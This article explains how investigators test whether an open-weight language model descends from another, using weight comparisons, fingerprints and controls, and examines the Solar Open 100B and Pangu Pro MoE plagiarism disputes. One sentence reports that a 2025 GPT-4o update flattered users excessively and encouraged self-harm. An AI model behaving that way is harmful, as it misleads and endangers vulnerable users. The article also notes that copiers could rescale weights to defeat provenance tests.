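# Tracing unauthorized descendants of released model weights

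## What it means for one model to descend from another, and what a test can show

A large language model is a program that turns input text into output text through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that determine the result of those steps are the model's weights, or parameters, and even a modest model has several billion of them. Developers set the weights by training, in which software compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, over trillions of words. Some companies keep the finished weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, release what are called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

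Nobody can recall model weights once they are released, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and anyone who downloads them can study, modify, share and run them. Some people modify or just rename a released model and present it as their own. Whether anyone else can then show where the model came from depends partly on the available tests and partly on what "came from" means.

### Weights and random starts

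A model's weights are stored in tensors, which are grids of numbers with a fixed shape. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the tensors. Before training, the software fills the tensors with random numbers, a step called random initialization.

A model's random starting weights still affect its weights after training. A typical layer contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. Reordering the units, and the next tensor's columns to match, leaves the model's output exactly the same. Even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. The usual training rules treat every unit alike, so which unit takes on which function depends on the random start, not the data. Two models trained on identical data from different starts therefore end up with weights that do not match number for number, even when the models behave much the same.

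Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, checked this directly. They trained two models of the same seven-billion-parameter design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and compared them at four points up to 18 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their tests gave no reliable sign of a relationship at any point. That is a short training run by current standards, but there is similar evidence from fully trained models. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on compressing stored models, subtracts the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from those of three models that other developers made from it. The differences are small and cluster around zero. The differences from a Mistral model with the same architecture are far larger.

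Cosine similarity is a common measure of this closeness. It treats each model's list of weights as an arrow, and equals 1 when two arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports values between 0.9975 and 0.9999 for four models and the Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 models they started from. Cisco, which published a lineage-testing tool in 2026, expects essentially no correlation between independently trained models.

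### How people make descendants

A descendant is a model trained or built from another model's weights, and that other model is its base model. An independent model is one trained from its own random initial weights. The table lists the main ways to make a descendant.

| Method | What the maker does | Do the tensors keep their shapes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the base model further on a small, specialised dataset | Yes |
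| Continued pretraining | Trains it further on a large body of text, sometimes with a new vocabulary | Yes, apart from the vocabulary tables if the vocabulary changes |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers likelier | Yes |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more compatible models, often as a weighted average | Yes |
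| Quantization | Rounds each weight to fewer bits, for instance from 16 to 8 or 4 | Yes, though the file may pack them differently |
| Pruning | Removes layers, hidden units or single weights | No, unless the maker only sets single weights to zero |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | Turns a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, into one with several parallel blocks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them per token | Partly: the attention tensors can stay as they were, while the feed-forward part changes |

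Shape matters because the simplest test compares weights at the same positions in each model. If the shapes stay the same, even extensive further training may not hide a model's origin. Llemma, a mathematics model, went through 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself, and Zhu and colleagues still detected the connection easily.

Merging leaves an unusually clear trace. The experiments in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) give one model a share α of the mixture and the other a share 1 − α, with α running from 0.1 to 0.9. In a simple weighted average, each merged weight is αa + (1 − α)b, where a and b are the parents' weights at that position. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that every mainstream merging method is close to linear in this way within each tensor. A sample of the merged model's weights is therefore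 the same mixture of the parents' weights at those positions, and an investigator who has both parents can try to solve for the proportions.

Pruning can hide a model's descent from some weight-based tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with pruned versions of itself and found that direct weight similarity almost vanished, while a second weight-based measure stayed below 0.58. These measures failed to detect inheritance that other methods can still find after pruning. Zhu and colleagues first matched corresponding hidden units, then identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had supplied each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

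Developers also chain these steps, for example by fine-tuning a merged model and then quantizing the result. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore allows a model to have several true origins, so a match with a grandparent can also be correct.

### Four claims that disputes run together

Similarity between two models does not establish that one descends from the other, though an accusation of copying may rest on nothing more. Unrelated models may share an architecture, a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) or a manner of answering. Open LLaMA, for example, has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch. Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution*, a set of definitions, includes this example and lists eight kinds of similar models that do not count as related.

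Models can also share training data or outputs without sharing weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which passes on behaviour without copying weights. Definitions differ on whether this counts as descent. Zhu and colleagues class a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random initialisation, while Cisco's document counts formal distillation as descent. Cisco's definition makes sense for a security team worried about inherited behaviour, but it includes descendants that a comparison of weights can't be expected to detect.

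Comparing models by behaviour and by weights can give different results. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and some from Nvidia's own. Nvidia also documents using Qwen models to generate training data. In the comparison of behaviour, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the nearest neighbours of the Nemotron models with Nvidia's own weights, against 14.9% of the whole catalogue. In the comparison of weights, they made up 11.9% of the nearest neighbours, against 12.0% of the catalogue. This pattern fits an influence through data without shared weights, but the two catalogues differ and the study does not attribute the resemblance to a particular cause.

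The claim that one model started from another's weights is about a past event. Chang and colleagues point out that lineage is a fact about how someone made a model, and a fingerprint (a trait that identifies a model and its descendants) is only a signal of that fact. The signal often doesn't show the direction of descent. If A resembles B, A may come from B, B may come from A, or both may come from a third model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) first establishes that the models are related, then treats direction as a separate problem and uses a third model from the same family to address it.

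The final claim is that the use was unauthorized, meaning that it breached the licence or terms under which the developer released the base model. Measuring the weights cannot settle this. Many licences allow anyone to modify and sell the model on certain conditions, so a proven descendant may be lawful.

### Who wants to know

Developers want to enforce those licences. Customers, investors and rivals want to know whether a company that advertises a model as "trained from scratch" really trained it that way. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes one such case, in which fingerprinting exposed a Stanford student group's model as a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM.

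The safety reason for tracing descendants is that a developer cannot recall open weights once they are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in such a model, the remaining option is to find the products built on it and warn their owners. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces 16,977 vulnerable models into more than 5,000 software repositories, and onward through chains of fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing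 harmful models in circulation as a priority.

Documentation is not enough to establish a model's descent. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, has a field for naming a base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Over 60% of the models there have no stated parentage, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Casper and colleagues also found no mention of provenance techniques in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and several image and video generators.

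### What a test can show

How much a test can show depends heavily on the investigator's access to the suspect model. An investigator with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send it queries and study the replies. Black-box access is usual when a company runs the model as a service.

Suppose the investigator has the weights of a suspect model with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B. The null hypothesis is that the two are independent. One of the procedures of Zhu and colleagues begins by measuring the distance between the two sets of weights. It then shuffles the interchangeable parts of one model, chiefly its hidden units, 99 times at random, and measures the distance again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is nothing special, and the original distance is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred.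 If one descends from the other, each unit still lines up with its counterpart until the shuffling breaks the match, and the original distance should be the smallest. Ties aside, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / 100,

where k is the number of shuffles that bring the models closer together than they were. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. For Vicuna 7B v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, p was 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give. For Open LLaMA it was 0.26.

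The chance that one model descends from another depends partly on how common descendants are among the models tested, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance of descent. A high p-value does not prove independence either, because someone who copies a model can defeat this test by reordering the hidden units, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a test that better withstands such reordering, but its p-value has no mathematical guarantee.

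The investigator must also choose a threshold at which a result counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.05, a valid test will wrongly flag one independent pair in twenty. For the two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data, four tests at four stages gave sixteen p-values, one of which was 0.027. That value would look like evidence of copying if it were the only result, but chance would produce about one value below 0.05 among sixteen.

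A test's performance at a given threshold is described by two rates. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that it wrongly labels descendants, and the true positive rate is the share of real descendants that it correctly identifies. Cisco tried its tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, calling a pair related if its similarity score reached 0.70. It reports four errors, all on heavily altered relatives. The true positive rate was therefore 51 in 55, or 93%. There were no false positives, but with only 56 unrelated pairs, the real false positive rate could still be about 5%. Both rates also depend on how descent is defined. Cisco's errors include distillation into a much smaller network, which Zhu and colleagues would count as unrelated if it had its own random start.

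A test can have high overall accuracy and still miss most descendants. On a benchmark of 149 models, Shao and colleagues measured the share of descendants each method detected at a 1% false-positive rate. The best method with white-box access detected 99%, and the best with black-box access detected 36%. Yet the black-box method had an overall accuracy of 89%, because most pairs in the benchmark were unrelated, so "unrelated" was usually the right answer.

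None of these scores means much without controls, which are models of known origin tested in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in output probabilities than two independent models did. An investigator who looked only at the Code Llama figure could not have known that it was uninformative. Good controls are scarce because few developers disclose everything that went into a model. For this reason, Chang and colleagues used Google and Meta models for comparison but declined to call them verified independent controls.

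Available methods fall into three families. Weight comparisons look for inherited weight values, or for patterns in them that survive modification, and need white-box access. Behavioural tests compare the models' outputs. They can find resemblance between models that share no weights, so *TokenPrint* (2026) presents its results as hypotheses about lineage for closer analysis. Planted marks are secret responses to secret inputs, or statistical signals in the weights or outputs, and the developer must add them before releasing the model.

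## Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air: an accusation its author revised

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is running a contest to build a national AI model, using computing power that the government helps to provide. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage led the five teams in the first round. The Asia Business Daily's *Endless Debate Over Independence of Korean AI Models* explains that the rules require a model that the team designed and pretrained from scratch, and exclude fine-tuned foreign models. According to the startup news site KoreaTechDesk, the ministry looks for random starting weights and a training history that it can trace. A team could therefore break the contest rules by submitting a descendant of another model, even if that model's licence allowed it.

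Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 102.6 billion parameters, according to the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another Korean startup, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of submitting a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model of about the same size from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Sionic AI had also entered the contest but missed the final round, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

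Ko's evidence came from LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers passing through a model at a steady size. In the variant that both models use, the software takes a list of 4,096 numbers, x₁ to x₄₀₉₆, and computes

yᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / (root mean square of x).

The γ values are scales that the model learns in training, usually starting from 1. Each layer has two sets. Ko compared Solar's scales with GLM's and found them nearly identical by cosine similarity, which press reports put at 96.8%.

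For most weights, a figure like that would be strong evidence of descent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares independent models and reports cosine similarities of only 0.09 between Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA and 0.16 between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. But those comparisons cover the models' weights in general, and LayerNorm scales behave differently.

### Upstage opens its records

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied on 2 January with a public session in Seoul. About 70 people from industry and government attended and some 2,000 watched online, DigitalToday reported. Kim showed training logs and checkpoints. The model's prediction error started high and fell gradually, while its scores on a standard knowledge test rose, as normally happens when a model is trained from random weights.

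A model that started from GLM's weights would have begun near GLM's level. Upstage's technical report, dated three days after the session, plots Solar's progress against GLM-4.5-Base. Solar matched it on English tests only after nearly 11 trillion training tokens, and on Korean tests after about 17.8 trillion. If the training records are genuine, they are better evidence about Solar's origin than any LayerNorm similarity score. Early checkpoints make the records easier to verify because outsiders can compare those checkpoints directly with GLM.

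Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim correctly said that the LayerNorm scales make up about 0.0004% of Solar. Its 48 layers each have two sets of 4,096 scales, for a total of 393,216 out of 102.6 billion parameters. Kim concluded from this that the other 99.9996% of Solar was completely different from other models, but the share of LayerNorm scales has no bearing on how similar the remaining weights are. KoreaTechDesk went further and reported that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters "matched" GLM's.

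Kim also pointed out that Solar's tokenizer shares about 80,000 entries with GLM's, or 41% of Solar's 196,000. The overlap is 53% of GLM's roughly 150,000 entries, which is also below the 70% that Kim described as typical of related tokenizers. This is good evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but it doesn't rule out that the model was derived from GLM, because a developer can give an existing model a new vocabulary and continue training it.

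The tensor shapes are stronger evidence against the accusation. Solar has 48 layers and GLM-4.5-Air has 46. According to the technical report, Solar uses experts in every layer, whereas GLM-4.5 begins with dense layers, and the two models' experts differ in width. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change any of these shapes. To turn GLM-4.5-Air into Solar, Upstage would have had to add layers, replace dense blocks and resize the experts, which hold most of the model's parameters. That is possible in principle, but much more elaborate than what Ko described.

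GLM-4.5-Air played a small part in Solar's development. Upstage collected answers from it and other models to train a classifier that rates the difficulty of questions, then used the classifier to select training data. Using GLM-4.5-Air's outputs this way would not make Solar's weights descend from GLM-4.5-Air's.

Ko apologised soon after the session. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* dates the apology to 2 January, while The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* dates it to 3 January. Ko accepted that the cosine similarity of layer values could not show whether two models share weights and, in DigitalToday's translation, regretted going public "without more rigorously verifying the basis".

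### The complaint about code

After deleting the original report, Ko made a separate complaint that Solar appeared to use most of GLM's training code without credit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim replied that the major developers of open models do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have copied it.

Upstage did acknowledge that its inference code, the program that runs a finished model, contained open-source elements from Zhipu AI, and it updated the licence wording. A user then pointed out on the discussion page for Upstage's *Solar-Open-100B* that the file credited the dense version of GLM-4, but much of its code closely resembled the mixture-of-experts version, including a distinctive variable name. Upstage agreed. The version of Solar's code in Hugging Face's Transformers library now imports its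 main components from the GLM-4 mixture-of-experts code by name.

So the complaint about attribution had some substance. But it has no bearing on where Solar's weights came from, because a developer can train a model from scratch using someone else's code.

### Why unrelated LayerNorm scales look alike

By mid-January Sionic AI had published a new analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, in its own GitHub repository. The analysis withdraws the inference from LayerNorm similarity and explains what was wrong with it.

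LayerNorm scales are nearly all positive. Two lists of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction whatever pattern they contain, and if the numbers in each list are close to their average, the two directions almost coincide. Take a = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and b = (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). One list rises and the other falls, so their patterns are exact opposites. Their cosine similarity is nevertheless

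(0.9 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.1 × 0.9) / (0.9² + 1.0² + 1.1²) = 2.98 / 3.02 ≈ 0.987.

The remedy is to subtract each list's average before comparing. Both averages here are 1.0, which leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1). The cosine similarity of these centred lists is −1. This is their Pearson correlation, r, which depends only on whether the two lists rise and fall together.

The size of the distortion can be worked out in general. Let u and v be the standard deviation of each list divided by its average. Then

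cosine = (1 + r·u·v) / √((1 + u²)(1 + v²)).

If the lists are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the cosine depends only on how spread out each list is relative to its average. A spread of 23% in both lists gives a cosine of 0.95, and a spread of 10% gives 0.99. A score can therefore be high simply because both models' scales stay fairly close to their averages.

Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the numbers. Solar's scales average about 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's about 1.0, which is obvious on a graph but doesn't affect the score.

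### What the controls contribute

Sionic AI recalculated the comparison using correlation and added models of known origin. The table gives its results for the scales at the input of each layer.

| Comparison | Relationship | Raw cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air, matched layers | In dispute | 0.950 | 0.013 |
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air, mismatched layers | In dispute | 0.940 | 0.011 |
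| Solar and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two models' mismatched layers provide a baseline for comparison. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, Solar's layer 10 should resemble GLM's layer 10 far more than GLM's layer 30. Sionic AI compared all 47 × 47 combinations and found almost no difference between matched and mismatched layers. The comparison also covers the possibility that someone inserted or removed a few layers near the start, because Solar's later layers would then have resembled GLM layers a few positions away.

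The accusation did not compare Solar and GLM with an independent model such as Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. Phi's LayerNorm lists are the same length as those of Solar and GLM, and their raw cosine similarity with each is about 0.99. Any threshold low enough to classify Solar as a descendant of GLM would also classify Phi as one.

Real relatives can have a high correlation. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, and the correlation between the two models is close to 1. Sionic AI also found that fine-tuning had changed some of the LayerNorm scales, so the match isn't a trivial result of leaving them untouched. The changes were tiny and affected more than 90% of the scales in the first three layers but fewer than 10% from layer 13 onwards.

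With 4,096 unrelated pairs of numbers, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative. Solar's average of 0.013 is about that size and barely higher than the figure for mismatched layers. On this measure, Solar is similar to Phi and very different from INTELLECT-3.

There are few controls, however. INTELLECT-3 has nearly the same scales as GLM, so comparing it with Solar and Phi adds little new information. That leaves one independent model and one lightly fine-tuned descendant. Comparing GLM with INTELLECT-3 shows that correlation survives light fine-tuning, which is what Ko alleged. The comparison doesn't show how much would survive trillions of tokens of further training.

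### Reconciling the figures

Sources give the similarity between Solar and GLM as 0.95, 96.8% or 0.99. Sionic AI reports 0.95 as the average over matched layers and 0.99 for layer 27, the best match. It also gives 0.99 as the figure in its original claim. The Asia Business Daily attributes the 96.8% to "certain sections" of the model, so it may be an average over some of the layers. Positive scales inflate all three numbers in the same way.

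Sionic AI's figures for Phi also seem to come from the best-matching layer. Solar reaches 0.99 in its best layer too, so the table doesn't show that Phi resembles GLM more closely than Solar does.

The revised analysis is also internally inconsistent. Its detailed table reports an average cosine of 0.9497 across the 47 matched layers, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. Even one layer at 0.99 would raise that standard deviation to about 0.006, so the table and the plotted results cannot both be right. The third decimal place in these results deserves little trust, but the main finding doesn't depend on it, because the gap between a correlation near 0 and one near 1 is far larger than any such error.

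### What the revised analysis leaves open

Sionic AI lists the relationship between Solar and GLM as "unclear" and says that LayerNorm alone cannot show whether Solar is independent. The scales it analysed in detail make up less than 0.0002% of a 100-billion-parameter model. This is about half of Kim's 0.0004% because Sionic AI counts one set of scales per layer instead of two.

The scales are also easy to disguise. Doubling one γ value and halving all the weights that multiply the resulting number in the next step leaves the model's output unchanged apart from rounding. A copier could repeat this with different factors to give the scales almost any pattern, which would eliminate the correlation with the original. A correlation near zero therefore removes Ko's evidence for descent but does not rule descent out. There is no sign that Upstage did this, but the LayerNorm figures alone could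 not reveal it.

A fuller test would compare the large tensors that hold almost all of the model's parameters, or the internal activity they produce. Sionic AI recommends two published methods for this, HuRef and REEF, but did not apply either to Solar.

### The ministry's decision

For the official finding, a panel of ten outside specialists instead reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). On 15 January the ministry announced that Upstage had advanced to the second round. In the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that Upstage had met the requirements for designing its own model and training its own weights. The experts treated the criticism of its references as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect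 whether it passed.

This supports Upstage's account more directly than the revised LayerNorm analysis does, because the panel examined how the company had trained the model. But the ministry declined to publish the scores of teams other than LG, so outsiders have less evidence than the panel had.

In the same announcement, the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, whose model used a vision encoder (the part that turns images into numbers) with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The two measures agreed here. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a correlation above 98.9%. Naver's own technical report stated that the company had used the existing weights unchanged, so the ministry did not have to infer the encoder's origin from these numbers. The contest rules did not allow this use of the weights, although the licence did.

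Upstage passed the second evaluation in August 2026, along with SK Telecom and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* reports that the government plans to choose the final two teams at the end of the year.

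## Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B: an accusation and a denial

Six months before the Solar dispute, an anonymous group accused Huawei of presenting a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as its own work. Huawei had released the model, Pangu Pro MoE, on 30 June 2025. It is a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, and Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes training it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 of its own Ascend chips. The claim mattered because US export controls limit China's access to Nvidia chips and, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei wanted to show that models trained on Ascend chips could compete with the world's best.

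On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B, which means converting a dense model into a mixture of experts and training it further. It lists six names but no institution. According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), the person behind the post claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

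Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*). The lab acknowledged reusing open-source code from other language models and said that it had kept the copyright notices (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI had found one of these notices, naming Alibaba's Qwen team, in Pangu's code. As in the Solar case, reused code doesn't show where the weights came from.

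By 7 July the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Neither The Decoder nor zhangxinyue explains who removed it.

### How the fingerprint works

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The step uses four weight matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). Yoon and colleagues compute a fingerprint from these matrices as follows.

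1. For every matrix in every layer, calculate the standard deviation of its weights, σ, which measures how widely they spread around their average.
2. List the results in layer order. This gives four curves, one each for Q, K, V and O, with one point per layer.
3. Normalize each curve by subtracting its average and dividing by its own standard deviation.
4. Calculate the correlation between each curve and the corresponding curve of the other model. If the models have different numbers of layers, first stretch the shorter curve by interpolation.

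The normalization makes the curves easier to compare on a graph but doesn't change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on the average or scale of each list.

The method takes little compute, and it still works after some attempts to hide copying. Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change the fingerprint, because a matrix's standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of its entries. For the same reason, though, the method doesn't compare individual weights, and two otherwise unrelated matrices can have the same standard deviation. It reduces the roughly 3 billion attention weights in Pangu's 48 layers to 192 numbers.

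As with Solar's LayerNorm scales, a copier could disguise the curves without changing most models' output, for instance by doubling one layer's Q weights and halving its K weights.

### What HonestAGI found

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

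Yoon and colleagues also checked some known descendants. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same curves as the original, and so did two community models derived from Qwen2.5-7B. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its curves stayed close to the dense model's.

The paper also compares the feed-forward weights, the other main part of each layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B again look very similar, while those for Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differ. But the paper shows only graphs for this comparison, without correlation figures, and one contrasting pair is weak evidence of how much the curves normally differ between models.

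None of the checks involved a known descendant with close to 13 trillion tokens of further training. Yoon and colleagues cite Pangu itself as evidence that the fingerprint survives that much training, but that argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu descends from Qwen.

They also had to account for Pangu's tokenizer, which differs from Qwen's. They guess that Huawei kept the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) for tokens in both vocabularies and started the rest from random values. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, showed that something similar is possible. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer, reset all its embeddings to zero and trained it further, then tested whether the embeddings of shared tokens lined up with those of the original model. The link was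 not significant after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but after 3.3 billion the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Descent may therefore be detectable after relatively little further training, even if the tokenizer has been replaced.

### How unusual is a correlation of 0.927?

The usual p-value for a correlation is misleading here because it assumes that the points on each curve are independent. But neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, and the interpolation step relies on smooth curves.

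Most of the pairs in the paper's comparison had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. With 48 independent points, a correlation of 0.3 would have a p-value just below the common threshold of 0.05, and a correlation of 0.5 would have one of about 0.0003. An ordinary significance test would therefore have flagged nearly all of these pairs, including models from different companies with no known connection.

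A shared trend can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose the standard deviation rises in proportion to the layer number in one model and in proportion to its square in another. Over 48 layers, the correlation between the two curves is 0.97, higher than the average for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. Real curves are more irregular, but the example shows that a high correlation may mean little when both curves are smooth.

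A comparison with other models is more informative than a p-value, but twelve models is a small sample. Only 11 of their 66 pairs include Pangu, and many of the models come from the Qwen family. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 layers and attention matrices of the same dimensions. No independent model in the sample matches them in both depth and width, so the comparison can't show how much of the similarity comes from the shared dimensions.

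Those dimensions could themselves be a sign of copying, but according to its technical report, Huawei simulated designs with 40 to 64 layers and a range of widths, then chose one that ran especially well on Ascend chips.

Similar training methods might also produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues themselves suggest that the curves reflect a model's architecture and training procedure as well as its history. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that this statistic partly saturates on models from the same series, with scores bunching near the maximum, and attributes the higher similarity to their shared architecture and training pipeline.

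### How the fingerprint performed in later tests

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the fingerprint with the paper's own method on 60 pairs of base models and known descendants and 90 pairs of independent models. The fingerprint's AUC was 0.957, meaning that a randomly chosen related pair would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 96% of the time. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it found only 75% of the descendants, and the results varied greatly with how developers had made the descendants.

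| How developers made the descendant | Share found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Adding images, audio or video | 100% |
| Upcycling | 80% |
| Pruning | 40% |
| Continued pretraining | 30% |
| All 60 pairs | 75% |

Each category has only ten pairs, so these percentages are rough. Still, Huawei's alleged method combines upcycling with very long continued pretraining, and the fingerprint is less reliable for both than for ordinary fine-tuning.

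Missed descendants are a concern even though Pangu scored high. The fingerprint missed a quarter of the real descendants because some independent models scored at least as high as those descendants did. The threshold could flag at most one percent of the 90 unrelated pairs, which is less than one pair, so it had to exclude them all.

Scores for unrelated pairs also varied widely. Even the highest-scoring group, the descendants made by reinforcement learning, averaged only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for unrelated pairs. Zeng and colleagues report detection rates but not the correlation at the detection threshold, so their results don't show whether a correlation of 0.927 would count as a match.

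The fingerprint did much better on Shao and colleagues' benchmark of 149 models, where Zhang and Goldstein measured an AUC of 0.995 and detected 99.2% of descendants at a 1% false positive rate. They note, however, that the benchmark contains no pruned or enlarged models. The two sets of results are compatible if the fingerprint works well on lightly altered descendants and poorly on some heavily altered ones.

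### The insider's account

The most specific allegations came from an anonymous writer who claimed to work on the Pangu team. The writer's Chinese-language account, *盘古之殇* (roughly, "The Sorrow of Pangu"), dated 6 July, alleges that another group within Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE by continuing to train Qwen2.5-14B. Colleagues reportedly told the writer that this group tried to remove traces of Qwen, partly by deliberately training on bad data. The writer adds that this took enough computing power to train a comparable model from scratch.

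The account makes similar allegations about other Huawei models, including an earlier 135-billion-parameter model that it traces to Qwen1.5-110B. But it says the writer's own team did train a later model of that size, Pangu Ultra, from scratch. It also describes replacing the tokenizer of an older Pangu model, which took at least a trillion tokens of further training. If that is true, Huawei had already done the kind of conversion that HonestAGI could only speculate about.

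These details make the account worth investigating but don't verify it. The writer is anonymous, relies partly on what colleagues said, and offers no internal records, citing the risk of being caught. The writer even concedes that HonestAGI's analysis may not be strong enough. Huawei's records would make it easy to check one claim, that within days of starting training, the new model matched an established 38-billion-parameter Pangu model in internal tests.

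### Weighing the two sides

The accusers' best argument is that Pangu resembled Qwen2.5-14B more closely than Alibaba's own models generally resembled each other. If similar training methods explained the match, other Qwen models should have matched Qwen2.5-14B at least as closely, because Alibaba made them all. Huawei says it trained Pangu independently, on different hardware. The resemblance also appears in all four attention curves and in the feed-forward weights, although these come from the same layers and so aren't separate evidence. The insider named the same base model, but had already seen HonestAGI's paper.

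In Huawei's favour, nobody in this dispute has published evidence that any individual weights match. Eleven comparisons are too few to show how often an independent model would reach 0.927, especially one with the same dimensions. Huawei's technical report also describes a complete training run in phases of 9.6 trillion, 3 trillion and 0.4 trillion tokens.

But the accusers dispute that report, so it can't settle the matter by itself. The press quotations from Huawei's statement contain no measurements, training logs or early checkpoints. Upstage presented logs and checkpoints the day after Ko's accusation.

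The correlation is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish descent or support the paper's claims that Huawei may have fabricated its technical report and that the model's main contributors probably knew of misconduct. Bin Adil and Aamir use the same curves as one of four signals in modelDNA, which reports at most that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's.

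### What would settle it

No one appears to have published a verdict on this pair based on a stronger test. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and classed it as having an "unclear origin", but they don't discuss whether it is related to Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir, looking back on the dispute in July 2026, complain that no neutral party was able to recompute HonestAGI's numbers.

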